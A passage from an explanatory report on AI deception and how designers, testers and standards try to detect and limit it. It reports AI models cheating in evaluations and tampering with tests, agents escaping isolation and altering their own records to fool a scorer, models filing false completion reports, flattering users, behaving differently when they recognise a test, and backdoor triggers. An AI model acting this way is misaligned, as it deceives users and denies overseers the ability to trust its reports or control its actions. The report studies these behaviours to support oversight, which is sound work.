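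Shkolnikov also tested whether the models were pursuing the agent's stated aim. Telling them that the agent's objective was to maximise returns made concealment more attractive to both. If they had been following that objective, the same instruction should have made concealment less attractive when concealment lost money. Instead, the effect shrank but did not reverse. For Gemma, under positive questions, it was 12 points when concealment protected the gains and 3 when it forfeited them. This result is tentative because the models often failed checks on whether they had registered the pay-offs correctly.

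### Where the strategy came from

In the last experiment, some prompts gave the models a motive for concealment by stating that the agent's objective was to preserve its gains and that the company would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. Other prompts also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade to Amy as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Large gaps remained when the models could reason before answering.

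A motive alone was therefore much less effective than a motive with a script. Shkolnikov leaves open the possibility that models can work out deceptive strategies for themselves, but notes that a strategy missing from the prompt could still come from training. As far as he knows, no experiment has shown that a deceptive objective originated in a model.

That standard may be impossible to meet. A model's behaviour always results from its training and its input, so a critic can attribute any objective to one or the other. People also acquire their motives from somewhere, and nobody excuses a swindler because someone taught him to swindle. The buyer of the crashed car needs to know whether the chatbot will mislead her, whatever the source of the behaviour. The source matters more to whoever has to correct the fault. If the tactic is in the prompt, the dealer can delete it, but if it comes from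 training, the developer may have to retrain the model.

The study covers two fairly small models, which mostly answered yes-or-no questions in invented stories. The objection about role-play also applies to the trading experiments. Amy's ignorance may have a smaller or larger effect on a model that takes her for a real person.

### Testing what models admit

Some questions about deception can be answered without knowing what the model believes. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. It covers five languages in text and speech, and is based on how real users raise the question. A system that claims to be human gives the user a false belief, whatever the system believes about itself. The result would be useful to users even if researchers couldn't agree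 on whether the system was lying or had absorbed a false identity from its instructions, as Gemini did with the name Qwen.

AISI has also looked at agents, whose actions leave a record. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models search a simulated computer system for a hidden string of characters. The rules limited how the models could search, and nobody told them to cheat. AISI counted it as cheating if a model broke these rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution.

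All five models tried it, each in a minority of its 475 runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

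These are minimum figures because AISI searched the records with another language model, which may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

When AISI then asked the models about what they had done, they did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. This differs from the refusal to admit wrongdoing that Constantin reports. A model that denies an action in its own record has made a false statement, but one that calls the action acceptable may only be mistaken. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

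The models' written reasoning did not settle the matter either, since it often contained nothing about the cheating. In some runs, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Those runs are better evidence that the model was aware of the rule, and a later denial in one of them would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

AISI could learn more by adapting Shkolnikov's method. In half the runs, it would tell the model that the questioner had already read the full record, and in the other half that the questioner had seen only the final answer. If models admitted more when told the questioner had read the record, their silence in the other runs would suggest concealment. If they admitted equally little in both, they would more likely be confused about the rules.

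AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Test results are therefore a less reliable guide to a model's behavior in real use when the model suspects it is being tested.

### What records of use can show

Records of use don't rely on invented stories, and they can reveal harm that no tester thought to look for. But in these records, nobody has changed one thing while holding everything else constant, as Shkolnikov did with Amy's knowledge. The company that runs the model also usually holds the instructions, training data and logs that would show why the model acted that way.

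#### The flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had previously limited this sycophancy.

On that explanation, this was a case of sycophancy. It was also deception on the functional account if the praise earned approval by misleading users, and not merely by its warm tone, but OpenAI did not publish which was true. OpenAI could investigate by comparing how users rated two warm replies that differed only in whether the assessment was accurate or inflated. If the inflated version earned more approval only from users who believed it, the training signal was rewarding deception.

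An outsider without the company's data could still test whether a model's flattery is strategic or habitual. She could submit the same business plan as her own, as a rival's, and as her own with a note saying an expert had already assessed it for her. If the flattery were habitual, the model's assessment would depend on whose plan it was, but not on what she already knew about its quality.

Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from strategic deception because researchers can measure it in a model's behaviour and probably reduce it by ordinary training. They still cite concerns that agreeable chatbots may reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. The GPT-4o update supports their view, since OpenAI could identify the sycophancy and remove it. But the company did so only after releasing the update. None of the checks it used to decide on a release tested specifically for sycophancy.

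#### The agents that altered their records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Some of the agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

Commentators disagree about what it shows. Santos Paulo (2026), in *'Oh my god!': 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, presents it as a sign that models are starting to lie on purpose, and quotes David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who thinks models now hide what they're doing because honesty would keep them from their goal. Shkolnikov sees strong evidence of capability and of the risk of losing control, but none that the models had deceptive aims of their own. The task supplied the objective, and the surrounding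 software kept prompting the models to continue until they met it.

The two views are compatible, because an agent can deliberately conceal its actions while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. It is harder to establish whom the agents were trying to mislead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that whenever the agents stated a reason for altering records, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

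This case is best described as attempted deception of a program. The agents' written reasons make error unlikely, and there was no user to flatter. Some definitions would exclude the case because they require the deceiver to mislead a person, or to succeed. Those exclusions should do little to reassure someone deciding whether to trust such an agent, because a false record can mislead an engineer who reads it later, whoever it was meant for.

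Researchers could test the description by rerunning similar agents in a secure copy of the environment. Some agents would learn that the scorer checked only their final answer, others that it read the whole record, and others that a person read the record. If agents altered records only when a program would read them, their stated reasons would be credible. If they altered records just as often when a person would read them, the risk to people would be more direct. Agents that altered records when neither a program nor a person would read them would probably be acting out of habit.

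*AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026), also from that summer, reports a UK government agency's finding that models from two leading companies, acting on their own, adopted false identities and deceived humans during cyberattacks. If that finding is right, it is a clearer case of deception than the altered records, because the models used the false identities on people to help the attack. We would again need the prompts and logs to tell whether the models worked out the tactic or took it from their instructions.

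Outsiders have limited access to such evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had published the findings of its own investigation but had still not disclosed some matters. Duvenaud complained that the outside investigators had restricted access and a narrow brief.

#### The wrong voting rules

Before the November 2026 American elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered voters' questions. The researchers took the questions word for word from popular Google searches. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have led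 a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. A voter who knew only the average of 14 per cent would trust some of them too much and others too little. The radio network NPR reported these results alongside its own test, and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

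The answers are most likely errors. A chatbot's maker gains nothing obvious when a voter misses a deadline, so they seem to lack the benefit to the sender that *AI Deception* requires. A separate test also points to an ordinary cause, unreliable sources. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. Many contained errors, such as a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The chatbots had often cited websites that were wrong and appeared to be partly AI-generated.

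That evidence explains many of the errors in the Post's guides, but it can't rule out other causes in a different study with different questions. The direction of the errors would be more informative. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late. One such answer shows nothing about motive, but researchers could count how many of the wrong deadlines were too late and how many were too early, and record which party's voters each would have affected.

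Outdated web pages should produce some deadlines that are too early and others that are too late, or deadlines that match last year's calendar. Investigators would have reason to look for deception if the false deadlines were too late mainly in districts that favoured one party, and the official pages for those districts were no harder to find. The deception could come from the company, a supplier of its data or someone who had planted false pages for chatbots to cite.

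Sycophancy would produce a different pattern. A researcher could ask half of the users' questions neutrally and rephrase the other half to reveal a hope, such as "I can still register next week, can't I?" If the chatbots gave late deadlines more often to the hopeful questions, they would be telling voters what they wanted to hear. The study probably could not have detected this, because its questions came from search suggestions, which seldom reveal such hopes.

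## Design methods for machines and interfaces

Tests and records of use can reveal that a machine misleads people, but usually only after it is built. Designers have also looked for ways to build machines and interfaces that people trust about as much as is warranted. Some methods give users better evidence of what a machine can do, some slow users down before they accept its advice, and others try to make the machine itself honest.

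An example can show how the methods differ. An engineer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page to a website and run the site's 40 tests. The agent writes the page, but 12 of the tests need a mail server that it cannot reach. It reports that the page is finished and the tests pass. The agent may have made an honest mistake by misreading the output, or it may have learned to report success in training because graders gave higher scores to work that seemed finished. The engineer has to decide whether to publish the page but cannot tell from the agent's report which explanation is right.

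### Signals of ability

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) uses the term "algorithmic assurances" for parts of a program designed to calibrate the user's trust. For example, a coding agent could state how likely its code is to work, or warn that it has seldom handled a similar website. An assurance may raise or lower trust.

Assurances are part of a cycle. The engineer's trust affects which tasks she gives the agent and how closely she reviews its code. The agent's work and assurances then change her trust, which affects what she delegates next. Israelsen and Ahmed call assurances "telling" if they are the same for every user and "tutoring" if they adapt to the user's experience. With tutoring, a newcomer might see examples of the agent's past failures that a regular user no longer needs.

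Israelsen and Ahmed want designers to calibrate people's behaviour rather than their stated trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not reflect the increase. By this standard, a confidence figure succeeds if the engineer checks the bad reports and accepts the good ones, even if her rating of the agent never changes.

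The evidence that such signals help is mixed. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, confidence figures seemed to help on visual puzzles but not on law-school questions, where they were less informative. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people trusted and relied on a device for identifying combat targets more if they knew how reliable it was. Information about reliability can therefore change what people do, but it improves their decisions only if it is accurate.

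Israelsen and Ahmed include benevolence and integrity in their definition of trust, but they focus on assurances about competence, predictability and whether the situation is normal. This approach treats a false report as a failure of ability, so it needs no account of deception. It suits an agent that misread its test output, but not one that has learned to claim success even when its tests fail.

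### Confidence without belief

A confidence figure can also mean more than one thing. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's reported belief, or how likely it rates its answer to be true, from its commitment, or how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. The two usually agree in a sincere speaker, but a liar may firmly defend a claim he thinks is false.

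The researchers told three models to give false answers about ethically charged decisions and to make the answers seem honest. In a second version, they also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify. The table gives average ratings for the deceptive answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Commitment: told to seem honest | Commitment: also told to maximise confidence | Belief: told to seem honest | Belief: also told to maximise confidence |
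|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The extra instruction raised commitment in every model, while belief stayed close to zero. Training could have a similar effect without such an instruction. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence or told it to deceive. On two other benchmarks, the share of deceptive answers with high commitment rose from 5 to 40 per cent and from 8 to 37 per cent, while average belief hardly changed.

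Commitment seems to persuade people. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings. In 78 per cent of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment. The answers may also have differed in other ways, so commitment was not necessarily the cause.

Low belief, however, was a useful warning sign. In tests where nobody had asked for a falsehood, Asad and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen deceptive answer had a lower belief rating than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Qwen's figures were 88 per cent on one benchmark and 86 on the other, and GLM's were 72 and 83.

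The warning sign failed for some models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a message contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was a female name, two of these models behaved as though they believed their false answers, giving them average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87.

The engineer's interface should therefore prompt the agent for the probability that all 40 tests ran and passed, rather than for its confidence in its work. This would expose some false reports, but not those the agent had learned to treat as true. The question might become less useful if developers rewarded agents for reporting high probabilities, because agents would then have the same incentive to inflate them as in the Confidence Game.

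### Appearance that matches capacity

People judge machines by their looks and manner as well as by the figures they display. Malle, Fischer and colleagues explain in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* why looks and manner can mislead. Following a speaker's gaze suggests that a person is paying attention and understands, but a simple program can make a robot do the same without understanding anything. People also expect a robot's skills to come in the combinations they know from other people. A parent could easily assume that a robot that can tutor a child would also recognise that the child is choking, but it may be unable to.

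Malle and colleagues recommend what the German designer Dieter Rams called honest design, which does not make a product seem more powerful or valuable than it is. Designers can apply this to individual features. In research they cite, arms, fingers and torsos led people to expect a robot to perceive, learn and act, while eyelashes, skin and clothing led them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. A warehouse robot may need arms, but eyelashes would only encourage people to believe falsely that it has feelings or a sense of right and wrong.

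Simply telling people about a robot's limits may not work. Manufacturers are under pressure to impress funders and journalists, users don't read manuals, and some reactions to eyes and speech are automatic. In one study, children who had seen a demonstration of a robot's mechanical nature interacted with it as socially as other children did. A robot can correct expectations as it works by saying that it can't do something, but such remarks can interrupt the task or make users suspect that something is wrong.

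*Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust* (Atkinson and Clark, 2013) includes an anecdote that suggests appearance can strongly affect even expert users' trust. Astronauts said that safety and predictability were the key to their trust in Robonaut, a robotic assistant, but its developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally overcame the astronauts' distrust. If the developers were right, trust rose without any improvement in what the robot could do.

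The study of children comes closest to a test among this evidence, but it examined disclosure rather than design. A better test would give people robots that are equally capable but look different, then measure whether people with the plainer robot delegated only the tasks it could perform.

Malle and colleagues call the mismatch deception when someone intends it, for instance to sell the robot. This applies the intentional account to the maker, so it leaves out a reassuring manner that a machine acquired in training without anyone planning it. The design method also misses machines that look as capable as they are but make false statements.

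A coding agent's fluent reports can give the impression that it ran the code before describing it, as a careful colleague would. An honest design would list each command with its result and mark any tests that were not run. It would also prevent the agent from writing "I double-checked" unless the record contained a second check. These changes would correct a false impression of the agent's abilities, but they would not stop an agent from making false entries in a list it wrote itself.

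### Making users think first

Designers can also change how users receive advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three interfaces meant to stop people from quickly accepting an AI's advice. One asked people for their own decision before showing the advice, one showed the advice only on request, and one made people wait for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with interfaces that simply showed the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

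More recent experiments show how much overreliance can remain. In the study by Jones and colleagues, many people abandoned correct answers they had already given and felt sure of. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to ask for the AI's answer said "I don't know" almost as rarely as people who saw it automatically. Neither study was designed to test these interfaces, so the pauses may have helped somewhat.

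Answering before seeing the agent's work helps most when the user has her own evidence. Before opening the agent's code, an engineer can list the files the agent should have changed, and may then notice that it left one unchanged. She cannot work out in advance whether the tests ran, because she did not see the agent's run.

If the agent can read a user's notes, it learns what she expects, and a sycophantic agent could write its report to match. The interface should therefore hide her answer from the agent until the agent has submitted its own.

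This method does not depend on any account of deception, because it treats wrong advice the same way whatever caused it. However, it misses falsehoods that users cannot detect by thinking harder, and it takes up their time. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to people does little good if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

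### Stated and checkable signals

Assurances, an honest appearance and pauses for thought mainly help the engineer judge what the agent can do. An untruthful agent can exploit the signals these methods add. It can state a high probability of success, fill in a plain list of commands or agree with the answer the engineer wrote first.

One argument is that signals a user can check are harder to fake than statements. For example, a log from a separate computer that ran the tests is stronger evidence than an agent's statement that the tests pass, provided the agent cannot edit the log.

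Suppose an agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks but claims to have finished them all. An engineer cannot use those claims to decide which tasks to accept, but she could run separate tests that finished work always passes and unfinished work passes one time in ten. In that case, 73 tasks would pass, of which 70, or 96 per cent, would be finished. More persuasive reports from the agent would not change that figure.

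A model can make test results unreliable by tampering with the tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes an evaluation of an OpenAI model by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimates of how long a software task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and it considered none of them reliable.

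If an agent like this got 24 of its 30 unfinished tasks past the engineer's tests, only 74 per cent of the tasks that passed would be finished. That is little better than taking the agent's word. A checkable signal is harder to fake only if the agent cannot control the check. The tests should therefore run where the agent has no access and include some that it has never seen. For more serious risks, the engineer's company may also need an outside organisation to carry out checks.

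### Training models for honesty

Developers can also try to train the agent not to make the false report. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model released in 2025, on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were too large. In other tasks, the browsing tool returned errors, or the user asked about an image that was not there. The table compares the model with its predecessor, o3.

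| Where OpenAI looked for deception | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Representative sample of ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The figures for ordinary use come from a program that read the models' written reasoning. When OpenAI tested this program on conversations with known answers, it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive ones, and 81 per cent of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. The comparison suggests that the newer model was more honest in ordinary use as well as in tests, but it does not isolate the effect of the training, because the two models also differed in other ways.

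The improvement was not uniform either. Apollo Research reports one exception in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. When instructed to pursue a strong goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for o3. In 18 per cent of runs, GPT-5 maintained the falsehood during an audit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test close to the engineer's problem. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, including false claims about completed actions and checks. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

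Honesty also varies widely among Anthropic's Claude models. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the company's published results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of coding sessions with failing tests and missing features 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 3.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

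Honesty training has a difficulty of its own, which is that graders may reward lies they fail to notice. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a method called SOLiD that uses a lie detector to direct the graders' attention:

1. Researchers train the detector on a model's internal activity while it processes answers they know to be truthful or deceptive.
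2. The detector examines pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. It sends suspicious answers to a careful, expensive grader and the rest to a cheap one.
3. The researchers use the graders' preferences to train the model.

In the experiment, the graders were simulated. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that passed the detector scored 2 and a lie that the detector flagged scored −1. If a lie's score is s, the chance that the graders prefer it to the truthful answer is

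eˢ / (eˢ + e¹)

An undetected lie wins 73 per cent of the time, and a flagged lie 12 per cent. With a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, 34 per cent of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still contained undetected deception after training, compared with 14 per cent for a model with 405 billion.

The larger model did better, but about one answer in seven still contained undetected deception. The detector also worked poorly when its training examples differed from the material it was used on, and could then flag too many truthful answers to be practical. To use it on a coding agent, a company would probably need a good collection of lies about coding to train the detector.

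OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Applying this definition doesn't require proof that the model intended to deceive, but it does require a record of the reasoning or actions to compare with the answer. The definition doesn't cover a false answer that the model's reasoning also treats as true. Designers can still reward a model for admitting failure, whether or not it planned to mislead anyone.

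Training that targets only explicit plans to deceive would miss many lies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 20,428 cases in which language-model agents broke promises in games. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and rated how aware they seemed to be of the deception. For most of the models tested, the reasoning behind most lies showed little or no awareness. An agent can leave things out of its written reasoning, so low ratings do not prove that it was unaware. But they suggest that developers should train on whether an agent's reports are accurate, as well as on what its reasoning contains.

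### Honest or aware of the test

A model that behaves better in tests after training may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in several simulated settings. OpenAI reports that in one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

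Realistic tasks can reduce this doubt. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how each model would have continued them. Astra's actions drew 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent.

This makes it less likely that recognising tests explains the whole improvement. But the serious flags covered actions such as deleting data without permission, so they measure more than honesty. A model can also recognise a test without writing this down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

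For a more direct check, the engineer's company could occasionally block the mail server during real jobs and compare the agent's reports with the server's log. If the agent admitted the problem as often during these jobs as in OpenAI's tests, its honesty would probably not depend on recognising a test.

### Machines that reason about trust

Some researchers want machines to consider what their users will believe. Atkinson and Clark proposed agents that distinguish their own beliefs from a person's, predict how their actions will affect that person's trust, and use those predictions in their plans. They also want the agents to send signals that accurately reflect their internal state, which they call "honest" signals.

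Mirsky and colleagues suggest combining this older idea with language models. The language model would propose interpretations of what the user knows and wants, while a separate record would show how uncertain each interpretation is and what evidence supports it. Engineers could check this record for inconsistencies. The system would also estimate how much the user relies on it, base its stated confidence on its past performance on similar tasks, and act to reduce unwarranted trust.

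The coding agent could use such a record to avoid misleading the engineer. Like the simulated car dealer of Sarkadi and colleagues, it would predict what its listener will conclude from each possible answer, but for the opposite purpose:

1. It drafts the sentence "All the tests I ran passed."
2. It predicts that the engineer will conclude that all 40 tests passed.
3. It compares this conclusion with its own record, which shows that only 28 tests ran.
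4. It rewrites the report to state that 28 tests passed and that it could not run the other 12.

The draft contained no false statements, so checking for them would have missed the problem. The agent could also detect that the engineer had accepted its last 20 reports without opening the logs, and prompt her to open the logs for this one.

This design fits the intentional account because the agent avoids causing beliefs that it takes to be false. It does not prevent mistakes in the agent's own record. It may also miss habits that training favoured because they mislead people, if the agent does not represent that effect. Under the functional account, those habits would still be deception.

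Evidence is mixed on whether machines deceive people less when they predict how people will respond. Asking the model in the Confidence Game to predict the user's response reduced its bluffing, but the car in the driving simulator used its predictions about drivers to decide when to mislead them. Neither experiment tested a machine with a lasting model of one user's trust.

Atkinson and Clark recognised that an agent skilled in human social signals could become "dangerous and deceptive puppetry" unless those signals reflected its real state. They planned to study which signals make people see an agent as benevolent, because quick acceptance of a rescue robot could save lives, but a robot with no concern for anyone's welfare could send the same signals.

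Mirsky and colleagues would measure success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, rather than by whether they approve of the agent. The distinction matters for the coding agent because it could use a record of which reports the engineer never checks to warn her or to hide false claims. She would be better protected if she could read that record and run her own checks on the reports it lists.

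## Standards, laws and assurance

An engineer can rerun the tests a coding agent claims to have passed, but someone buying a used car can't check the dealer's chatbot this way and needs others to examine it for her. Engineers can show that a machine meets a stated requirement, standards bodies can agree on what to require, and regulators can punish makers whose machines or advertisements mislead people. All three need a description of deception precise enough to check.

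### Specifying honesty

Assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system has a certain property. Engineers specify what the system must do, test it against that specification, and argue from the results that the system has the property.

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a group of research projects funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation, held a workshop in 2021 on how to specify trustworthy systems. The resulting paper, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), describes ten unsolved problems. It lists seven factors that can make a system trustworthy, including robustness, security and explainability, but does not list honesty. Anyone writing a requirement that a machine must not deceive would still face several of the ten problems.

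Rules written for people rely on shared understanding. The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Lessons and examples teach learners what counts as cutting in, but an engineer has to define it for a machine. "Do not deceive customers" is at least as vague. The table shows five attempts to make this rule precise for the dealer's chatbot, which has access to each car's history.

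| The chatbot must... | Possible test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing false about a car | Compare its answers with the cars' true histories | Treats honest mistakes as deception |
| Say nothing that contradicts its records | Add a crash to the records, then ask about crashes | Allows "it passed inspection" as an answer |
| Never intend to mislead | No agreed test | Researchers cannot observe a model's intentions |
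| Leave no buyer with a false belief that its records could have corrected | Ask buyers afterwards what they believe | Depends on how carefully buyers read |
| Mislead buyers no more often when a sale depends on it | Compare buyers' beliefs with and without a commission | Allows a chatbot that misleads buyers equally in both cases |

The last version is closest to the functional account, because it concerns whether the chatbot misleads people more when misleading them pays. Testing it also requires a large sample. Suppose 4 per cent of buyers come away with a false belief whether or not there is a commission. With 1,000 buyers in each group, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the test could not confirm that the commission's effect was below one point. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 12,000 buyers in each group.

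The fourth version is impossible to guarantee because it depends on how the buyer reads the chatbot's answer. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with a warehouse robot whose specification required that it never hit a wall. Software that builds controllers from specifications would report that no controller could satisfy this one, because nothing in it prevented the walls from moving and hitting the robot. The engineers would have to add the assumption that walls stay still. Similarly, the dealer cannot guarantee what a buyer will believe if she only skims the answer. He could add the assumption that buyers read every answer in full, but this would make the requirement easier to meet by shifting part of his duty to the buyer.

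A system can also meet a specification in the wrong way. The paper cites medical systems that scored well at detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays by using irrelevant features of the images. A chatbot could likewise pass every test of its answers about crashes by refusing to discuss them. The dealer would then also have to require that it answer direct questions, and perhaps that it not hide the crash in a ten-page reply.

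### Arguing from tests to trust

Conventional assurance assumes that engineers can settle the requirements before a system goes into use, but a developer may retrain a chatbot every few months, and even good requirements can become out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore call for certification that continues while the system is running. Continued checks would also help with models that behave better when they recognise a test.

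*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, LeClair and colleagues, 2023) reviews assurance standards and outlines an assessment process. It stresses that makers need evidence of compliance with a broad range of qualities. Engineers often organise such evidence as an assurance case, which divides a large claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can challenge separately. A case for the dealer's chatbot might make four claims:

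- It answers direct questions about crashes in line with its records. The evidence would be tests with crashes added to the records.
- Commission does not affect how often it misleads buyers. The evidence would be the comparison described above.
- The version on sale is the version that the engineers tested. The evidence would be a log of every update.
- Real buyers use it much as the test buyers did. The evidence would be a sample of real conversations.

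A reviewer who accepts the first two claims may still reject the case because the dealer changed the model last week. The separate claims give her specific things to examine, unlike a single statement that the chatbot is honest. However, the case covers only the ways of misleading people that its writers thought of. All four claims could still be true if the chatbot began inventing rival buyers to hurry customers.

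### Standards for robots and autonomous systems

In 2010, experts convened by two UK research councils drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth states that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The accompanying commentary accepts that a robot pet may give comfort by seeming to have feelings, but warns that a manufacturer could make money by telling an attached owner that the pet has needs. It therefore proposes that anyone should be able to find out what a robot really is.

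This principle depends on the designer's purpose and disclosure. It would allow Paro, the robot seal, to comfort a patient, as long as nobody exploited her attachment to it. But disclosure does little for a patient with dementia who cannot remember or understand the explanation. The principles are also only advice, with no test or inspector, so compliance relies on makers' goodwill or pressure from customers and funders.

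IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021 by an international engineering association, turns on disclosure and is much easier to check. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. A manual explains how the system works and how it will behave in typical situations.
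2. Interactive training lets users try out such situations.
3. Users can ask the system why it has just done something.
4. Users can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user.

An assessor decides whether a system meets each level, and a company can use the same scale to specify what it wants from a supplier. The standard does not require every product to reach the same level. An assessor using the scale can more easily check that an explanation exists than that it is true. The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, but a navigation app could reach level 3 by answering "I chose this route to avoid traffic" when a petrol station had paid for the detour. To catch this, the assessor would have to compare the explanation with the causes of the decision, and a language model's stated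 reasons are often poor evidence of those causes.

The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, treats deception as a hazard, much as other standards treat sharp edges. Its list of ethical hazards includes intentional and unintentional deception, loss of trust, and addiction to robots. The standard guides designers through an ethical risk assessment: they identify possible harms, judge how serious and likely they are, reduce them, and check that the measures work.

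BS 8611 is concerned with a robot's effects, so a designer cannot dismiss a patient's false belief about a robot by saying that nobody meant to cause it. Its checks include user trials and examination of the software. But it is a guide, so it offers recommendations rather than requirements an inspector could use to pass or fail a robot. The designer also carries out the assessment, and a firm that profits from users' attachment to its robots has a reason to rate attachment as a minor hazard.

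### The European Union's ban on deceptive techniques

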